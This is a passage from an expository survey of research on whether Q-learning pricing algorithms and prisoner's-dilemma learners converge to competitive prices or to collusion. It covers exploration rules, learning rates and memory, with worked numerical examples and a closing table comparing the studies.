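After the third tremble, the sellers undercut each other down to 4, and then both jump back to 10. Each price war lowers the sellers' estimates for some low price, even though the prices alone show no progress. When a seller chooses a price because it has the highest estimate and later abandons it, that estimate must have fallen, since the seller's other estimates didn't change while it charged that price. This repeats until 10 is no longer attractive after a war.

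Xu and Zhao use this to rank the settled states. They compare seller 1's estimates of the prices below the common one, starting with the lowest price, and the state with the lower estimate at the first difference ranks lower. If these estimates are all equal, the state with the lower common price ranks lower. If the common price is also equal, the state in which seller 2 has the higher estimate of the price it should undercut with ranks lower. In the table, the first and third trembles lower seller 1's estimates, the sixth lowers the common price, and the others raise seller 2's estimate of 6. Xu and Zhao prove that from every settled state above the lowest price, some single tremble leads to a lower-ranked state. Because a computer stores numbers with limited precision, there are finitely many states, so the descent must end.

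The sellers leave the competitive price only if both tremble in the same round. Once they have settled on 4 and tried the other prices, they estimate the value of charging 4 as 4 and the value of charging any other price as 2. A seller who charges 10 alone sells nothing, and its estimate for 10 stays at 2. If both charge 10 in the same round, each earns 5 and raises its estimate for 10 to ½ × 2 + ½ × (5 + ½ × 4) = 4.5. Both then keep charging 10 because 4.5 is higher than their estimate for 4.

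If there are n settled states, a tree that leads to the competitive one can consist of n − 1 arrows that need one tremble each. A tree that leads to any other state must include an arrow out of the competitive one, which needs at least two trembles, so the tree needs at least n in total. The theorem about trees then implies that the share of time the sellers spend at higher prices vanishes at least as fast as ε.

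### Why the descent is slow

Six trembles were enough because only seller 2 trembled, and always onto a profitable price. Suppose that after the third tremble, seller 1 charges 4 by accident while seller 2 charges 10. Seller 1 earns 4, less than its usual 5. Yet its estimate of 4 rises from 5.55 to

½ × 5.55 + ½ × (4 + ½ × 10) = 7.28,

which is higher than at the start. The update adds the large profits the seller expects after it returns to 10, so even a bad experiment raises a low estimate. One such accident can undo the work of several price wars.

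Xu and Zhao therefore describe the process as a random walk. Exploring a profitable price tends to move the sellers towards the competitive state, and exploring an unprofitable one tends to move them away. If each tremble moves them one step closer with probability p and one step back with probability q, the expected number of trembles needed to cover L steps is

L/(p − q) + [q/(p − q)²] × [(q/p)ᴸ − 1].

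Twenty steps take about 180 trembles and 40 steps take about 380 when p = 0.3 and q = 0.2. If p and q are swapped, 20 steps take about 99,500 trembles and 40 steps take about 332 million.

In simulations with 100 possible prices and a tremble rate of one in ten billion, the wait grew faster than exponentially as the discount factor rose. A higher discount factor makes the walk longer and gives more weight to the future profits that inflate the estimates of unprofitable prices. The wait was manageable if at least one seller never explored unprofitable prices. Xu and Zhao use this to explain Lambin's earlier finding that prices become competitive when a new firm explores and the incumbent has stopped exploring.

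Raising the learning rate has a less regular effect on the wait. Larger updates reduce the number of steps but inflate estimates more. With a discount factor of 0.75, gradually lowering the learning rate first lengthened the wait, then shortened it sharply, and then lengthened it again.

Xu and Zhao conclude that the high prices in earlier simulations were a stage on the way to the competitive price. That is convincing for sellers without memory, but customers may still pay high prices until prices fall. Many of those simulations also let exploration fade, and if exploration fades too fast, sellers can stay at a high price permanently.

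Trembles are necessary because this evidence is missing. If each program could work out what every price would have earned against the rival's actual price, and updated all its estimates, the sellers could settle only in the competitive state. Xu and Zhao prove that they would then reach it without exploring.

### Another rate that can vanish

The prisoner's dilemma belongs to the same class of games, with cooperation as the high price and defection as the low one. Banchio and Mantegazza found that Q-learners without memory can keep cycling between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. They held ε fixed and let the learning rate go to zero, which replaces the random process with a smooth average path. If two learners start with the same estimates, their estimates stay identical along this path.

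When the learning rate is positive, one learner's random exploration makes the two learners differ, and their move toward defection depends on that difference. According to Xu and Zhao, Banchio and Mantegazza's theory fits simulations well at their original settings but less well elsewhere. For instance, the theory predicts more cooperation when exploration is rarer, but cutting the exploration rate ε from 10 percent to 0.001 percent reduced cooperation for a range of payoffs. With a learning rate of 0.005, learners ended up defecting even when defecting against a cooperator earned only 7 percent more than mutual cooperation.

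### Exploration that avoids bad estimates

Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, found that as experimentation stops, the learning rate and the payoffs determine whether learners without memory learn to cooperate or defect. This seems to conflict with Xu and Zhao's theorem, under which the learners defect at any learning rate.

The exploration rule explains the difference. Dolgopolov's analysis includes Boltzmann exploration, which applies the logit rule to the learner's estimates instead of actual payoffs. A tremble onto an action whose estimate is d below the highest therefore has a resistance of d instead of 1, even if that estimate is far out of date.

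Suppose the players in a prisoner's dilemma each earn 1 if both cooperate and 0.07 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 1.07 and the cooperator earns 0. As in Dolgopolov's model, δ is 0, so only current payoffs count.

- Two cooperators value cooperation at 1 and may value defection at as little as 0.07. A tremble onto defection then has a resistance of 0.93.
- Two defectors value defection at 0.07 and may value cooperation at as little as 0. For both to try cooperation at once has a resistance of only 0.07 + 0.07 = 0.14.

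If the learning rate is 10 percent, one round of accidental mutual cooperation raises the estimate of cooperation from 0 to 0.1. That is above 0.07, so both players keep cooperating. If the learning rate is 5 percent, the estimate reaches only 0.05 and they go back to defecting. Whether cooperation continues therefore depends on both the learning rate and the payoffs.

Under ε-greedy exploration, every tremble has a resistance of 1, however bad the action looks. Players can then leave cooperation through single trembles but need two simultaneous trembles to leave defection. Xu and Zhao's theorem requires the tremble probabilities of all actions to shrink at the same speed, which they don't under Boltzmann exploration. Dolgopolov's discount factor of zero doesn't cause the disagreement, because the theorem covers that case too.

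### Sellers who can retaliate

A seller that keeps no record of past prices cannot punish a rival for undercutting. If sellers remember past prices, a high price can be a best response, because a rival would retaliate against a cut. Trembles then determine whether sellers reach a competitive or a collusive equilibrium, rather than correcting a wrong action.

Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, study firms that choose quantities and remember a number of past periods. The firms use a version of Yang and Wu's rule for one-shot games rather than Q-learning. Under that rule, players test their beliefs and explore less when they expect higher payoffs. A firm now explores with probability ξ^f(V), where V is its expected discounted profit and f is again an increasing function.

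In the earlier market, the price exceeds the unit cost by 12 minus total output, and two competing firms each produce 4 and earn 16. If each produces 3, they share the monopoly profit and earn 18 each. A firm that cheats by producing 4 earns 20 once. If both firms then produce 4 for two periods as a punishment, the cheating firm earns 20 + 16 + 16 = 52 over the three periods instead of 3 × 18 = 54. Producing 3 is therefore a best response for a firm with a discount factor above about 0.62.

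Producing 4 forever also remains an equilibrium. But if f(V) is the average profit per period, a competing firm explores with probability ξ¹⁶ and a colluding firm with probability ξ¹⁸. If one exploring firm is enough to end either arrangement, collusion is harder to leave and survives as ξ goes to zero.

Wang and Wu prove that every stochastically stable state is collusive, meaning that even the least profitable firm earns more than the lowest competitive profit. If the firms are identical, their profits can get arbitrarily close to the most they could earn by all producing the same amount. The theorem requires that firms are patient, have long enough memory and observe rivals' outputs accurately. It also requires suitably chosen learning parameters and some combination of outputs that is better for every firm than competition. Longer memory never reduces the lowest profit that firms expect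 in these states.

These are demanding conditions for real pricing software. The firms need to know demand and their own costs, revise their beliefs on a common timetable, and restart the game repeatedly to collect data. Wang and Wu acknowledge these limits. Their result shows that a particular way of exploring can favour collusion even if nobody programs the firms to maximise joint profits, but it doesn't establish that existing software explores this way.

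### Q-learners with a memory of one round

Ordinary Q-learners can also have memory. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they can keep separate estimates for each combination of actions in the previous round. This allows strategies such as win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players did the same thing last time and defects otherwise. If one player defects by accident, both defect in the next round and cooperate in the one after. Two players who follow this strategy are in equilibrium if they are patient enough and trembles are rare.

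Bertrand and colleagues prove that a program playing against a copy of itself can learn this strategy after starting with constant defection. The copies share one set of estimates, and the starting estimates for cooperation must be high, within certain bounds. Mutual defection brings such a low reward that the copies soon switch to cooperating after it. At first they defect again right after cooperating, but the estimate for doing so also falls, and eventually they keep cooperating. Without exploration the copies always act alike, so their estimates never reflect what one would gain by defecting while the other cooperates. The copies can also move to cooperation with a small constant ε.

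That result does not show how long cooperation lasts if the learners keep trembling. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) measure the share of time that two separate learners spend cooperating when ε and the learning rate stay constant. They compare how easily random fluctuations in the estimates can upset each equilibrium.

In one example, two players each earn 0.8 if both cooperate and 0.1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 1 and the cooperator 0. Without trembles, a player who defects under win-stay, lose-shift gains 0.2 now and loses 0.7 in the next round, so cooperation is better by 0.7δ − 0.2, where δ is the discount factor. Under constant defection, defecting is better by 0.1. The larger advantage is harder for fluctuations to reverse, and cooperation has it if δ is above 3/7, or about 0.43. By Meylahn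 and Schäfer's formula, trembles raise this threshold to 0.54 at ε = 10 percent and 0.71 at ε = 20 percent, so more exploration favours defection in this example.

The formula is a rule of thumb, and Meylahn and Schäfer only conjecture that the shares of time settle at values that do not depend on the starting point. They tested the formula on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and settings, running each ten times for 200 million rounds. It scored about 0.95 at predicting whether mutual defection would take up more than half the time, on a scale where 1 is perfect and a constant prediction scores at most 0.5. It scored only 0.6 to 0.7 for mutual cooperation, because near the threshold the players spend much of their time choosing different actions.

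In these tests ε was between 10 and 20 percent. At lower rates of exploration and learning, the starting estimates often still mattered after 200 million rounds. So the simulations show that cooperation can last under steady exploration, but not which strategy would survive as ε goes to zero.

| Study | Memory of past actions | Exploration | Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Zhao | None | ε-greedy | ε to zero, learning rate fixed | Competitive price |
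| Banchio and Mantegazza | None | ε-greedy | Learning rate to zero, ε fixed | Cycles with some cooperation, from some starting estimates |
| Dolgopolov | None | Several rules, including Boltzmann | Experimentation to zero | Cooperation or defection, depending on learning rate and payoffs |
| Wang and Wu | Several periods | Rarer when expected profit is higher | ξ to zero | Collusion, under the stated conditions |
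| Bertrand and colleagues | One round | None, or ε-greedy with small ε | None in ε | Copies move from defection to cooperation |
| Meylahn and Schäfer | One round | ε-greedy, 10 to 20 percent | None | Defection loses its dominance if players are patient enough |
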